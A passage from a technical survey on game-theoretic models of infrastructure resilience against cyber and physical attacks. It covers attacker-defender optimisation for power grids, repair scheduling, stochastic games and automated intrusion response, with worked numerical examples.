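
A good controller keeps x close to its target in both modes, so the two modes produce nearly the same readings, L₀/L₁ stays close to 1, and the belief barely changes. Under simplified conditions without noise, Nguyen and Zhu prove an upper limit on how far one reading can shift the belief. The limit shrinks as the controller damps deviations faster and as x gets closer to its target. They call the effect "resilience-induced blindness".

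As a hypothetical example, a detector that starts with a 99% probability that the system is normal needs total evidence of log 99, or about 4.6, to raise the probability of compromise to 50%. If each reading supplies 0.5, ten readings are enough. If strong control cuts the evidence to 0.05 per reading, the detector needs 92. Doubling β reduces this to 46 but also doubles the weight of misleading readings. In Nguyen and Zhu's simulations, a more sensitive detector was only a partial remedy.

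The controller in the 2011 model switches to a new control law as soon as θ changes. A controller that must wait for a detector keeps using the wrong law until the change is detected, which can take longer the steadier the controller keeps the plant.

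## Reducing the problem to protection, attack and response

The hybrid games of the previous section need equations for every cyber state and a rate for every jump between states. This is impractical if an attacker can disable any combination of 20 breakers, because the grid then has 2²⁰ possible states, more than a million. Operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, including Brown and colleagues, avoid this problem by modelling only the decisions on protection, attack and response. They represent the physics as limits on what the operator can do, and their basic models need neither transition rates nor probabilities of attack.

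### The attacker against the operator

The core of the approach is the attacker-defender model, a two-level problem in which the attacker chooses what to disable and the operator then responds. Brown and colleagues write it as

max over x ∈ X of min over y ∈ Y(x) of cy

The attack plan x has one entry per component, 1 if the attacker disables it and 0 if not. X is the set of attacks the attacker can carry out, such as disabling any four power lines. The operator's activities y include the output of each generator, the flow on each line and the demand left unserved. Y(x) contains the activities still possible after attack x, and c gives the cost of each, with a heavy penalty for unserved demand. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For any given attack, the operator finds the cheapest way to run the damaged system, and the attacker picks the attack that makes this minimum cost as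 high as possible.

For a power grid, the operator's problem is a standard calculation called optimal power flow. In the version that Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, use, power into each junction must equal power out, no line or generator may exceed its limit, and the flow on a line is

P = B(θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends and B measures how readily the line carries power. The operator therefore cannot route electricity freely, because changing the angles to alter one flow alters others too. The formula is a linear approximation that leaves out energy losses and some voltage effects. If the attacker cuts the line, its flow becomes zero and its equation drops out. Grid operators may already solve models of this kind thousands of times a day, as Brown and colleagues point out, to check that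 they could survive the loss of any single component. Much of the data and software for the game therefore exists before anyone thinks about attackers.

In an invented example, a town needs 10 megawatts (MW) and has two lines. Line 1 can carry 10 MW at $1 per megawatt-hour (MWh), line 2 can carry 6 MW at $3 per MWh, and each MWh of unmet demand costs $100. With both lines working, the operator uses only line 1 and pays $10 an hour. The attacker can cut one line. Cutting line 2 would not change the cost, but cutting line 1 would force the operator to send 6 MW over line 2 and leave 4 MW unserved, at a cost of 6 × 3 + 4 × 100 = $418 an hour. The attacker therefore cuts line 1.

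Analysts can use the model on its own to compare defences they have devised. Brown and colleagues did this for the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil underground and pumps it to refineries and ports. With no defence, destroying the two storage sites cuts output to zero. If the government protects a "backbone" of components that connects the two sites to the rest of the network, an attacker must destroy at least seven other components to bring output below half. Securing a ten-mile zone around each site preserves three-quarters of capacity, however many attacks there are.

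### Merging two decisions into one calculation

Trying every attack works for two lines but not for a large grid, and standard software cannot directly solve a minimisation nested inside a maximisation. Brown and colleagues therefore replace the operator's problem with its dual. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Both levels are then maximisations and can be combined into one.

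They first change how an attack works in the equations. Instead of removing a line's capacity, the attack adds a surcharge to every unit that the line carries. If the surcharge is at least as large as the most that the operator could save by using the line, using it brings no benefit, and the cost is the same as if the line were gone. In the example, a MWh sent over line 1 costs $1 and avoids a $100 penalty, so a surcharge of $99 is enough. The merged problem is

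max over x, α, β of bα + uβ
subject to A′α + β ≤ c + Px, β ≤ 0 and x ∈ X

where b lists the demands, u the capacities and P the surcharges, while A describes how the activities balance supply and demand. The new variables α and β are prices. In the example, α is the cost of supplying one more MWh to the town, and each β is the change in cost from one more MW of capacity on a line.

With line 1 cut, an extra MWh of demand would go unserved, so α = 100. An extra MW on line 2 would replace a $100 penalty with $3 of transport, so β₂ = −97. Extra capacity on line 1 is useless, so β₁ = 0. The total is 10 × 100 − 6 × 97 = $418, the same as before. Since each entry of x is 0 or 1 and the prices are real numbers, the merged problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which good commercial software can solve.

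For larger systems, Brown and colleagues use Benders decomposition to split the problem between two programs. The first selects an attack, and the second solves the resulting power flow. The dual values from the power flow give an upper bound on the damage other attacks could do. The first program uses these bounds to select the next attack, so the method can find the worst attack without trying them all.

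### Adding the choice of protection

The attacker-defender model identifies the worst attack, and a planner might conclude that the components in it are the ones to protect. That can waste much of the budget. The defender-attacker-defender model puts protection in front of the other two decisions:

min over w ∈ W of max over x ∈ X of min over y ∈ Y(w, x) of cy

Here w records which components the defender protects, and W contains the plans that the budget allows. A protected component keeps working even if the attacker attacks it.

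Duality merges the inner two levels as before, but it cannot merge the outer level with them, because the attacker's choices are all-or-nothing and a problem with such choices has no simple dual. The solution method instead keeps a list of attacks. It finds the protection plan that does best against the listed attacks, finds the worst attack on that plan, adds this attack to the list and repeats. The plan's cost against the listed attacks is a lower limit on the best achievable cost, because an unlisted attack could raise it. The plan's cost under the worst attack is an upper limit, because the defender can guarantee that cost or less by adopting the plan. When the two limits are equal, the plan is optimal.

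Each round uses prices to estimate what protection would save. In the town example, one MW of restored capacity on line 1 saves at most $99 an hour, so protecting the line saves at most 10 × $99 = $990. The lower limit on the cost is then $418 − $990 = −$572. The true cost with line 1 protected is $10, so the limit is valid but very loose. Loose limits lead to more rounds, which is one reason three-level problems are much harder to solve than two-level ones. Brown and colleagues speed up the search by adding constraints that rule out plans already tried.

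They tested the model on a standard grid with 48 junctions and 69 lines, assuming that the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. Unserved demand cost $1,000 per MWh.

| Protection plan | Hourly cost after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The middle plan follows the rule of thumb a sensible planner might use, and it costs 28% more than the best plan. The best plan protects only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. The attacker no longer wants to hit the other two, because they did their damage in combination with lines that are now protected. Priority lists are unreliable for the same reason, since the best set of nine lines to protect need not contain the best set of eight.

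### An operator who can respond to any damage

The strongest argument for staged models is that they compute the operator's response, the last of the three decisions, so the modeller does not have to specify the system's trajectory after damage in advance. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, distinguish between models that describe how a system behaves and models that prescribe what its operator should do. A descriptive model, such as a fixed set of equations for decline and recovery, must allow in advance for every kind of damage and every response to it. A prescriptive model contains only the operator's aims and limits. When a component fails, the modeller deletes it and solves the same problem again to find the operator's best response.

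Alderson and colleagues do not assume that operators always find the best response. They claim that a model with roughly the right aims and constraints will behave much more realistically than one that ignores what the system is for. They add that infrastructure companies often run their systems with optimisation software. One objection is that people improvise after a disaster in ways that no model contains. They reply that any improvisation somebody can describe can be added to the operator's problem, and that no other method can account for the rest either. That still leaves the rest unpredicted.

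The demonstration uses a fuel network with 16 nodes. Two are depots holding 10 barrels each, and the other 14 need one barrel each. Moving a barrel along one link costs $1, and each barrel of unmet demand costs $10. The links have ample capacity, and the network is designed so that no single broken link cuts off a node. In normal conditions, the cheapest way to supply every node costs $25.

The worst single break raises the cost to $33 because fuel has to take longer routes, but every customer still gets a barrel. The worst pair of breaks isolates five nodes and raises the cost to $62, including $50 in penalties. The table gives the cost after the worst attack, assuming the defender has protected the best possible links and the attacker can see which ones.

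| Links attacked | None protected | 1 protected | 2 protected | 3 protected | 4 protected | 5 protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $32 | $30 | $29 | $27 | $27 |
| 2 | $62 | $50 | $47 | $47 | $42 | $40 |
| 3 | $87 | $80 | $67 | $64 | $49 | $43 |
| 4 | $113 | $82 | $74 | $71 | $63 | $55 |
| 5 | $131 | $104 | $96 | $80 | $65 | $59 |

Alderson and colleagues call each column a resilience curve. These curves show cost against the size of the attack, whereas the curves in the first section show performance over time. The designers' guarantee covers only the first row. After that, costs rise almost in a straight line, by between $18 and $29 for each further attack. Protecting five links flattens the curve so much that five attacks lead to a lower cost than two did at the start.

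The critical links and the defender's best plan both change with the size of the attack. The worst single break is between nodes 10 and 13, but the worst pair is 2–7 and 9–13. Alderson and colleagues also let the defender build new, invulnerable links at twice the cost of protecting an old one. With a budget of four units, the best plan is to build two links against two attacks, build one and protect two against three or four attacks, and protect four against five attacks. Since nobody knows how large an attack will be, a planner needs an investment that does well across the range. With a budget of two units, building a link between nodes 5 and 10 gives the lowest cost of the options they compared for every size of attack except two, where it is a close second.

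The method also works on realistic systems. Alderson and colleagues describe a model of the main roads and bridges of the San Francisco Bay Area, with traffic between every pair of 2,292 census districts. They had checked it against real rush-hour traffic, including during closures of the Bay Bridge. The model takes a few hours to solve. They found that blocking one short section of Interstate 880 for a day could disrupt commuters more than closing any of the seven major bridges for the same time, which few people would have guessed from a map.

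The argument about trajectories is stronger against fixed recovery curves than against hybrid games, whose controllers also choose their responses. Compared with hybrid games, staged models make damage simpler to represent. Deleting a line from a power-flow problem takes one change to the data, whereas a hybrid game needs new equations for the damaged plant. However, the hybrid game follows the plant from second to second, while the staged grid models ignore the cascading failures of the first minutes and start after operators have restored whatever the attack left intact.

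Alderson and colleagues also note that components in their model either work or are absent, which is an important limitation for studying cyber-attacks. The model does not cover a hijacked controller that keeps sending harmful commands, and they leave such cases to future research. Salmeron and colleagues exclude attacks on a grid's control system altogether, assuming that its owners have already secured it.

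### How repair times change the worst attack

So far the operator pays a cost per hour, and the model has no recovery. Salmeron and colleagues add it by dividing the time after the attack into periods, each ending when some of the damaged equipment returns to service:

max over x of Σₜ Dₜ × (min over yₜ of cyₜ)

where Dₜ is the length of period t in hours and yₜ is what the operator does during it. They assume that lines take 72 hours to repair, junctions 360 hours, and transformers and large substations 768 hours, or 32 days. Because these times are fixed, each period has its own separate power-flow problem, and adding recovery multiplies the number of problems without making any of them harder.

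On a test grid with a demand of 2,850 MW, the attacker has a team of six. Cutting a line takes one person, disabling a transformer takes two, and disabling a junction or substation takes three. Cutting six lines causes a larger immediate loss (1,373 MW) than disabling one substation and three lines (1,258 MW). But crews repair all six lines after three days, by which time the grid has lost 1,373 × 72 = 98,856 MWh. The substation stays out of service for a month, so the attack that includes it does more harm over the whole recovery.

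The attack with the largest total loss that Salmeron and colleagues found disables the large substation, a transformer in another substation and one line. It causes a loss of 557,712 MWh, more than five times the loss from cutting the six lines. If the owners make both substations invulnerable, the worst attack they found causes a loss of 272,160 MWh. Their search was heuristic, so worse attacks may exist. Still, a planner who looked only at the depth of the blackout would protect the wrong equipment in this example.

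Two members of the group, Salmeron and Wood (2015), later argued in *The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid* that fixed repair times are unrealistic for large transformers, because a utility can replace one quickly if it has a spare but may otherwise wait months for a new one. Repair times then depend partly on where the operator chooses to install the few spares available. This choice links the periods and makes the operator's problem much harder, because a spare installed at one substation is unavailable to the others for the rest of the recovery.

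The attacker's best plan depends on how many spare transformers the operator has. In one set of tests on the 48-junction grid, the attacker disabled substations when the operator had few spares, but switched to junctions when it had enough. On a model of a real US region with more than 500 substations, adding spares beyond four did not further reduce the cost of the worst attack on five substations, even though that attack disabled more than four transformers. The result depends on the assumed replacement times, and Salmeron and Wood advise a more detailed study before anyone acts on it. They found the best stock by solving the two-level model repeatedly with different numbers of spares, because the full three-level version was too large for them to solve.

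### Losing the switches as well as the lines

In the Naval Postgraduate School models, an attack damages equipment, but the operator always keeps control of what remains. *Resilience assessment framework for cyber-physical distribution power system* (Liu, Ruan and Shi, 2025) extends the three-level model to an attacker who damages power lines in a local distribution grid and, at the same time, cuts the control room's connection to some of the grid's remotely controlled switches. These switches can isolate a fault and supply customers by another route.

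Before the attack, the defender chooses which lines to inspect more closely and which switches to protect. The attacker then chooses which lines to damage and where to aim the cyber-attack. Either part of the attack may fail, with a probability that depends on the defences. For example, the chance of losing a switch is

p = pₐ(1 − D·p_d)

where pₐ is the chance without protection, D is 1 if the defender has protected the switch and 0 if not, and p_d is the chance that the protection works. The players care about the average result over all combinations of success and failure, whose number grows quickly with the number of targets.

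Restoration has three steps. After 1 minute, the operator isolates the faults and reroutes power using the switches that still respond. After another 30 minutes, crews have reached the other switches and operate them by hand. After 30 more minutes, they have repaired the lines and service is normal.

Two constraints on the first step link the cyber and physical sides. A switch that the control room cannot reach stays in its current position. If it was closed, it keeps a damaged section connected to undamaged ones, and the operator has to leave all of them without power. If it was open, it blocks an alternative route. The attack therefore does no direct damage through the switches and harms customers only by delaying recovery.

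The resilience index covers the whole 61 minutes:

R = 1 − (1 × L₀ + 30 × L₁ + 30 × L₂) ÷ 61

where L₀, L₁ and L₂ are the shares of load lost in the three periods, with more weight on important customers. Suppose that the attack first cuts off everybody, remote switching then reduces the loss to 50%, and manual switching reduces it to 25%. The system loses 1 + 15 + 7.5 = 23.5 minutes of full service, and R = 1 − 23.5/61 = 0.61. If no switch had responded, the loss would have stayed at 100% until the crews arrived. The total would then have been 38.5 minutes and the index 0.37.

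In the model by Liu and colleagues, the chances of success depend on the protection and the attack, but not on how the operator restores service. This lets them compute the best restoration for each pattern of damage beforehand, which removes the third level. An alternating method like the one described above then solves the other two levels, trying every possible attack on each protection plan.

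The model was applied to a standard 33-node test grid and a real 47-node grid in China, with an attacker who could attack three lines.

| Grid | Index with no defence | Index with four lines and four switches defended |
|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes | 46.73% | 72.01% |
| 47 nodes | 42.19% | 72.16% |

This reduces the loss from 32 to 17 minutes of full service on the smaller grid and from 35 to 17 on the larger. The best plans on both grids include inspecting the lines near substations and large local generators, and protecting switches at nodes where many lines meet, because those switches can stop a fault from affecting several branches.

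When the defender protected two lines and two switches, the strongest cyber-attack that Liu and colleagues tried raised the loss by 52% if the attacker also struck one line, by 47% with two lines and by 22% with three. The percentages probably fall because heavier physical damage leaves the operator with fewer alternative routes, so losing the switches matters less.

The three durations are inputs, however, so the optimisation determines how deep the loss is in each period but not how long the period lasts. In the model, an attacker cannot slow the crews down and a defender cannot hire more of them. In Ukraine, by contrast, intruders tried to prolong the recovery.

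The index makes this limitation hard to see because it covers only the time until recovery ends. If every step takes twice as long, the example loses 47 minutes of service out of 122, and R is still 0.61. If only the manual switching slows, to two hours, the loss almost triples, from 23.5 to 68.5 minutes, but the index falls only from 0.61 to 0.55. Over a fixed 8 hours, the index is 0.95 for the original recovery and 0.86 for the one with slow manual switching.

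### Making the recovery a decision

A game can account for the speed of recovery by letting the operator choose the order of repairs, as Ouyang and Fang (2017) do in *A Mathematical Framework to Optimize Critical Infrastructure Resilience against Intentional Attacks*. The order can matter even when the total work is fixed. Suppose one crew has to repair two lines. Line A serves 30% of customers and takes 6 hours to repair, while line B serves 20% and takes 2 hours. Repairing A first loses the equivalent of 3.4 hours of full service (0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 2), while repairing B first loses 2.8 (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6). The crew should start with line B because it restores more customers per hour of work.

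In a real network the value of each repair depends on which others are complete, so no such simple rule is reliable. Ten damaged components can be repaired in more than 3.6 million orders, and the modeller must find the best one for every attack the search considers. The benefit is that the model computes the trajectory's recovery phase, though the time to repair each component remains an input.

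Chen, Touati and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure*, go in the opposite direction. They simplify the physical system until they can derive the solution as a formula, and use this to study time directly. Their network is either connected or not. A designer builds links at the start, an attacker removes some at time τ, and after a further delay τ_R the designer can add new ones. The whole story lasts one unit of time. The designer's payoff is

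(time during which the network is connected) − c_D × (number of links built)

and the attacker's is the time during which it is disconnected, minus c_A for each link removed. Chen and colleagues look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's choice must be the best one at every stage, given what will follow. They find it by working backwards from the recovery.

An example with invented numbers shows how recovery and protection can substitute for each other. Connecting ten nodes takes at least nine links, and a tenth can close them into a ring that survives any single cut. Let c_D = 0.02, c_A = 0.16 and τ = 0.3. If recovery takes τ_R = 0.3, cutting one of nine links gains the attacker 0.3 at a cost of 0.16, so the attacker cuts it. The designer's payoff is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, including the cost of the replacement link. With a ring, the attacker has to cut two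 links at a cost of 0.32, which exceeds the gain of 0.3, so the designer gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If recovery takes only 0.1, even a single cut costs more than it gains, so the designer can omit the tenth link and get 0.82.

Fast recovery therefore deters attacks, a benefit that no fixed-duration model can show. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general, and add that a designer facing an attacker with low costs has to put more into protection beforehand. If c_A is greater than 1 − τ, the attacker never attacks, because even a permanent disconnection would gain it less than the cost of removing one link.

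Chen and colleagues also let the attacker choose τ, the time of the attack. If the designer is not going to repair the network, the attacker prefers to strike early, which keeps the network disconnected for longer. The attacker prefers a late date in one case, where the network is not connected to begin with, so the attacker gains by waiting and never strikes. To get such clear results, the physical model leaves out flows, capacities and partial losses of service.

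### Detection between attack and response

In the models so far, the response begins immediately after the attack or after a fixed delay. The operator cannot count on either when a cyber-attack is hidden. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) puts detection between the attack and response stages of a game about traffic signals.

The operator first sets the sensitivity of detectors at intersections. The attacker then takes over a limited number of signals and changes their timing to cause congestion. Safety hardware prevents conflicting green lights, so the model allows the attacker only to alter the share of traffic that each approach receives. Once a detector raises the alarm, the operator adjusts the signals still under its control until crews have reset the others. A linear program that follows vehicles from one short section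 of road to the next computes the congestion in each phase. The attacker's gain is

G = (T_A − T)·Δ_D + (T_M − T)·Δ_M

where T is normal congestion, T_A is congestion during the undetected attack, and T_M is congestion after the operator has responded. The detection delay Δ_D depends on both players' choices, while the time Δ_M that crews need to reset the signals is fixed.

An invented example shows why detection time matters. A conspicuous attack adds 600 vehicle-hours of delay per hour for the 2 hours before the operator detects it, then 200 per hour during 5 hours of repair, for a total of 600 × 2 + 200 × 5 = 2,200 vehicle-hours. A quieter attack adds only 300 per hour before detection and 100 per hour during repair, but it stays hidden for 6 hours, so its total is 300 × 6 + 100 × 5 = 2,300. An attacker who wants to cause the most delay would choose the quieter attack. If more sensitive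 detectors halve both detection times, the totals fall to 1,600 for the conspicuous attack and 1,400 for the quieter one, and the attacker would choose the conspicuous attack instead.

Greater sensitivity also causes more false alarms, and investigating each one adds C to the operator's loss, so the total loss is G plus C times the total rate of false alarms. In the example, better detection saves 700 vehicle-hours per attack. If investigating a false alarm is equivalent to losing 50 vehicle-hours, the change is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 14 extra false alarms per attack. This comparison depends on how often attacks occur, which the formula does not include. The formula adds the loss from one attack to the loss from false alarms per unit of time, as though one attack occurred in each unit. Laszka and colleagues stress that attacks are rare, so detectors set using the formula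 could be too sensitive, depending on the unit chosen.

Once the operator knows about an attack, the best adjustment of the signals is the same however the alarm arose, so the modeller can solve the response stage without considering the detectors. The attack stage is harder to solve. Laszka and colleagues prove that finding the worst attack is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Their practical method adds one signal at a time to the attack, always the one that increases congestion most, and gives each compromised intersection an extreme setting in which a single incoming road gets all the traffic capacity. They tested hundreds of generated road networks and found none in which a less extreme setting did more harm, but they have not proved that this always holds.

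## Modelling a continuing conflict as moves between discrete states

The staged models of the previous section end after one attack and one response, but real attackers may try for months before they get in, strike again during the repair, and come back a year later. A stochastic game (also called a Markov game) can model such a conflict for as long as it lasts, because at each step the players' actions determine both the loss and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953.

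The main argument for using stochastic games in this field is that the physics can be modelled outside the game. The modeller works out beforehand how much service each state loses, using any simulation that suits the system, and enters the result as a payoff. In a hybrid game, the modeller has to solve a differential game in every cyber state and repeat the calculation whenever the strategies change, as in the two-state generator example. A stochastic game with fixed payoffs needs only a table of them. Recovery is also easy to include, because it is another move between states. The solution gives the defender a plan for every state, including those in which service is degraded.

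The drawback is that information flows only one way. The modeller fixes the behaviour of the physical process's controller before the cyber game begins, so the controller cannot prepare for an attack that the game shows to be likely.

### Shapley's method on three states

Let v(s) be the total future loss when the system is in state s and both sides play as well as they can. Shapley's equation is

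v(s) = val { L(s, a, d) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) v(s′) }

where a and d are the attacker's and defender's actions, L is the loss in the current step, P gives the probability of moving to state s′, and "val" is again the value of a zero-sum game. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later losses.

Consider a grid with three states and invented numbers, in which each step is a day and γ = 0.9.

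- In the normal state there is no loss. The attacker tries one of two ways into the network and the defender can watch one of them. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if the defender is watching that entrance and 0.3 if not.
- In the compromised state the intruder has access but customers still have full service. Each day the defender removes the intruder with probability 0.3, the intruder cuts off customers with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing changes.
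- In the degraded state half the customers have no power, which costs 12 full-service hours a day. Crews return the system to normal with probability 0.25 a day.

Value iteration starts with all future losses set to zero. The first round gives values of 0, 0 and 12 hours for the normal, compromised and degraded states, since only the degraded state has an immediate loss. The second round gives 0, 5.4 and 20.1, because the compromised state's value now includes a 50% chance of losing 12 hours tomorrow (0.9 × 0.5 × 12 = 5.4). The third round gives 1.0, 10.0 and 25.6, as the normal state's value now includes the risk of moving to the compromised state. The values eventually converge to 23.9, 37.2 and 53.5.

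At those values, the small game in the normal state has a loss of 22.7 if the defender watches the entrance the attacker uses and 25.1 if not. Each player chooses between the two entrances with equal probability, so the value of the state is the average, 23.9. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, explain that the method always converges because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. In the example, 60 rounds are enough to bring every value within 0.1 hours of the answer.

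The defender could hire more crews, which would double the daily chance of repair to 0.5. The table compares this with keeping the ordinary crews but halving the chance of intrusion.

| | Ordinary repair | Faster repair | Ordinary repair, half the intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future loss from normal (hours) | 23.9 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Future loss from compromised (hours) | 37.2 | 24.0 | 30.5 |
| Future loss from degraded (hours) | 53.5 | 34.4 | 46.9 |
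| Long-run time in normal | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| Long-run time in compromised | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| Long-run time in degraded | 29% | 17% | 18% |

Faster repair cuts the average stay in the degraded state from four days to two. It also increases the time the system spends compromised, because the system returns to normal sooner and the attacker gets more chances to break in. The defender should use the extra crews if they cost the equivalent of less than about 6.7 service hours for each day they work.

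Whether preventing intrusions or speeding up repair is the better investment depends on the system's starting state and on whether the modeller discounts future losses. If the system starts in the normal state, preventing intrusions gives a slightly lower discounted loss because it postpones the first blackout. Without discounting, faster repair gives a lower long-run average loss, at 2.0 hours a day against 2.2 for prevention.

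The example also assumes that the chance of repair is the same every day, so a crew that has worked for a week is no closer to finishing than one that has just arrived. All these models share this weakness to some degree. With the ordinary crews, repair takes four days on average but more than ten days in about 6% of cases. A modeller can add states such as "repair half finished", but each one makes the game larger.

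### A game for protecting transmission lines

*A Stochastic Game Approach to Cyber-Physical Security with Applications to Smart Grid* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to wide-area protection, in which sensors across a grid send readings to a control centre that can disconnect lines to stop a disturbance from spreading. An attacker who falsifies the readings can make the control centre disconnect healthy lines.

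The test system has five junctions and six transmission lines, and each line has a pair of cyber nodes that collect data and pass it on. Each hour the attacker attacks one pair and the defender defends one. The state records which of the six pairs are working, so there are 2⁶ = 64 states. An attack always succeeds against an undefended pair and half the time against a defended one. If a pair has failed, defending it restores it with probability 0.5, unless the attacker attacks it again in the same hour. The defender therefore has to choose between protecting a working pair and trying to repair a failed one.

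The physics enters through six prices. Guo and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to run the intact grid, then repeated the calculation with each line missing. The extra cost ranges from $600 to $1,200 an hour. They also assumed that false data from one pair has a 50% chance of disconnecting its own line and a 10% chance of disconnecting each of the others. For line 4, the most expensive, the expected hourly cost of losing its pair is

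0.5 × $1,200 + 0.1 × $4,000 = $1,000

where $4,000 is the combined cost of losing the other five lines.

If the players care only about the current hour, the defender protects the pair on line 4 with probability 0.41 and never protects the pair on line 3, which is the cheapest. The attacker attacks line 4 with probability 0.18, less often than any other line it attacks. A saddle point requires this because if the attacker hit line 4 more often, the defender would always guard it, and the attacker would do better elsewhere. The published payoffs imply a game value of about $795 an hour.

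When Guo and colleagues set γ to 0.3, the value rises to about $1,458, because a pair that fails now can keep causing losses in later hours. The defender's probability of protecting line 4 falls slightly, to 0.37. These results are of little use for understanding long recoveries. With hourly steps, a loss five hours away has a weight of 0.2% at γ = 0.3 and only 8% at γ = 0.6, the highest γ they tried. Losses late in a repair that takes several days therefore have almost no effect on either player's choices.

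The model also oversimplifies costs by adding up those of the individual lost lines, as if losing two lines together always cost the same as losing each separately. In the defender-attacker-defender models, combinations of losses often did far more harm than the sum of their parts. A modeller could instead run a power-flow calculation for every combination of lost lines, but the number of calculations rises from 64 with six lines to more than a billion with 30.

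### Cascades and separate stages of attack

*Threat Assessment for Multistage Cyber Attacks in Smart Grid Communication Networks* (He, 2017) calculates the payoffs from cascading failures. An attack first disables part of the communication network. Parts of the power network that depend on it then fail, which cuts off power to more communication equipment, and so on until nothing more fails. Overloads can also spread the damage. In an invented example, a node normally carries 100 units and can tolerate 20% more. If a failed neighbour sends it another 30 units, it fails too and passes its own load on.

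The cascade determines the payoffs in a stochastic game about a multi-stage attack, in which each step depends on the success of the one before. The example attack has three stages. The payoffs include indirect damage, which a fixed value per line would miss. However, the cascade runs to its end inside the payoff calculation, so the players cannot interrupt it.

He also gives both players costs for their actions, which can mean the game is no longer zero-sum. Farooq and Zhu point out that a finite discounted game of this kind still has an equilibrium, but it may have several with different losses. A planner then needs a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

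*A game-theoretic approach to model and quantify the security of cyber-physical systems* (Orojloo and Azgomi, 2017) separates breaking into the computers from disrupting the physical process. The two tasks take different skills, and the defender can interfere with either. To use invented figures, if breaking in takes 60 days on average and learning enough to disrupt the process takes another 30, the attacker needs 90 days on average. If the defender also finds and removes intruders after 30 days on average, and both times are random with constant rates, half the intruders are removed before they do any harm. If they then have to start again, the average time to disruption rises to 150 days. Doubling the time it takes to break in would have the same effect, so the cheaper measure is the better one. A model with a single "attack succeeds" probability could not compare the two measures.

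### An attacker who waits between actions

An attacker can also exploit the physical process by letting one failure spread before causing the next. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Power Systems Defense Against Dynamic Cyber-Attacks*, Hasan, Dubey and colleagues let the attacker choose when as well as where to act. The defender first chooses which substations to protect. The attacker then gains control of protection equipment at a limited number of substations and uses it to disconnect lines. The model is deterministic, so the state of the grid at each step follows from the attacks and overloads so far.

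On a standard test grid with 39 junctions, the worst simultaneous attack found on two substations disconnects 84.3% of demand. Attacking the same two substations one after the other raises the loss to 96.6%. The first attack overloads other lines, which disconnect automatically to prevent damage, so the second attack hits a weaker grid and the failures follow a different path. On a 57-junction grid, spacing out three attacks raises the loss from 50.7% to 54.2%.

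Timing makes a much greater difference when the targets are poorly chosen, as the results for six random components show.

| Test grid | Six random components, all at once | Same components, best timing found |
|---|---|---|
| 39 junctions | 14.0% of demand lost | 61.0% |
| 57 junctions | 9.2% | 47.9% |

A defender who tests only simultaneous failures could therefore wrongly dismiss a set of components as harmless. On the 39-junction grid, protecting two substations reduces the loss from the two-part timed attack from 96.6% to 84.3%, the same loss that the simultaneous attack caused with no protection. Protecting 18 substations reduces the loss from the timed attack by 89%.

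Hasan and colleagues build up each attack one component at a time. The running time of this method grows slowly with the attacker's budget, whereas that of an exhaustive search grows exponentially, but the method may miss more damaging attacks. A greater problem is that the operator does nothing once the attack has begun. They note that cascades can take minutes or hours, and an attacker who waits gives the operator that time to reduce demand or reconnect lines. The model also leaves out repair, so it shows how timing deepens a blackout but not how timing affects recovery.

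### A response engine that cannot see the state

Most of these games assume that both players know the current state. In practice, a defender has alerts from intrusion detectors, some of them false. *Game-Theoretic Intrusion Response and Recovery* (Zonouz, 2011) describes a program that chooses responses automatically from such alerts, because waiting for an administrator gives the attacker more time. Simpler automatic systems use a fixed table that matches each alert to a response. These systems are fast, but nobody can list every combination of alerts in a large network, and the tables leave out the cost of responding.

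*RRE* (Zonouz, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) describes a "response and recovery engine" that starts from an attack-response tree. The top of the tree is an event that the defender wants to avoid, and below it are the smaller events that could cause it, joined by "and" or "or". The tree also contains the responses that can undo these events. For example, operators might lose control of the breakers if the main server *and* its backup fail, *or* if the network link fails. Restarting either server would deal with the first cause but not the second.

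The engine converts the tree into a stochastic game automatically. It moves first in a Stackelberg game against the attacker. Since it cannot observe the true state, it works with probabilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a server has an intruder, and that a detector raises an alert for 90% of compromised servers and 5% of healthy ones. After an alert, the chance of an intruder is

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.49

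A response can be right before anyone has confirmed the attack. For example, if restarting the server would lose 2 service hours and leaving an intruder there would lose 10 (both figures are invented), the engine should restart it, even though the alert is slightly more likely to be false than true.

Local engines deal with individual computers, and a global engine selects responses for the whole network. Zonouz tried the design on a SCADA network, which operators use to supervise and control industrial equipment.

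Speed is the main difficulty. If each basic event at the bottom of a tree has either happened or not, every additional event doubles the number of states, and 30 events give more than a billion. Zonouz measured how the time to choose a response grows with the size of the tree, and improved the scaling by having the engine look only a limited number of moves ahead. As with the similar moving-horizon method for hybrid games, the engine may miss a threat that lies beyond its horizon. Researchers also use learning methods for games too large to solve exactly.

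### Games about when to act

Changing a password takes control away from an intruder who has stolen it, but the defender may not know whether anyone has. Games of timing address how often the defender should change it. In FlipIt, one such game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource. Either can move at any moment to take control at a fixed cost, but a player who moves while already in control incurs the cost and gains nothing.

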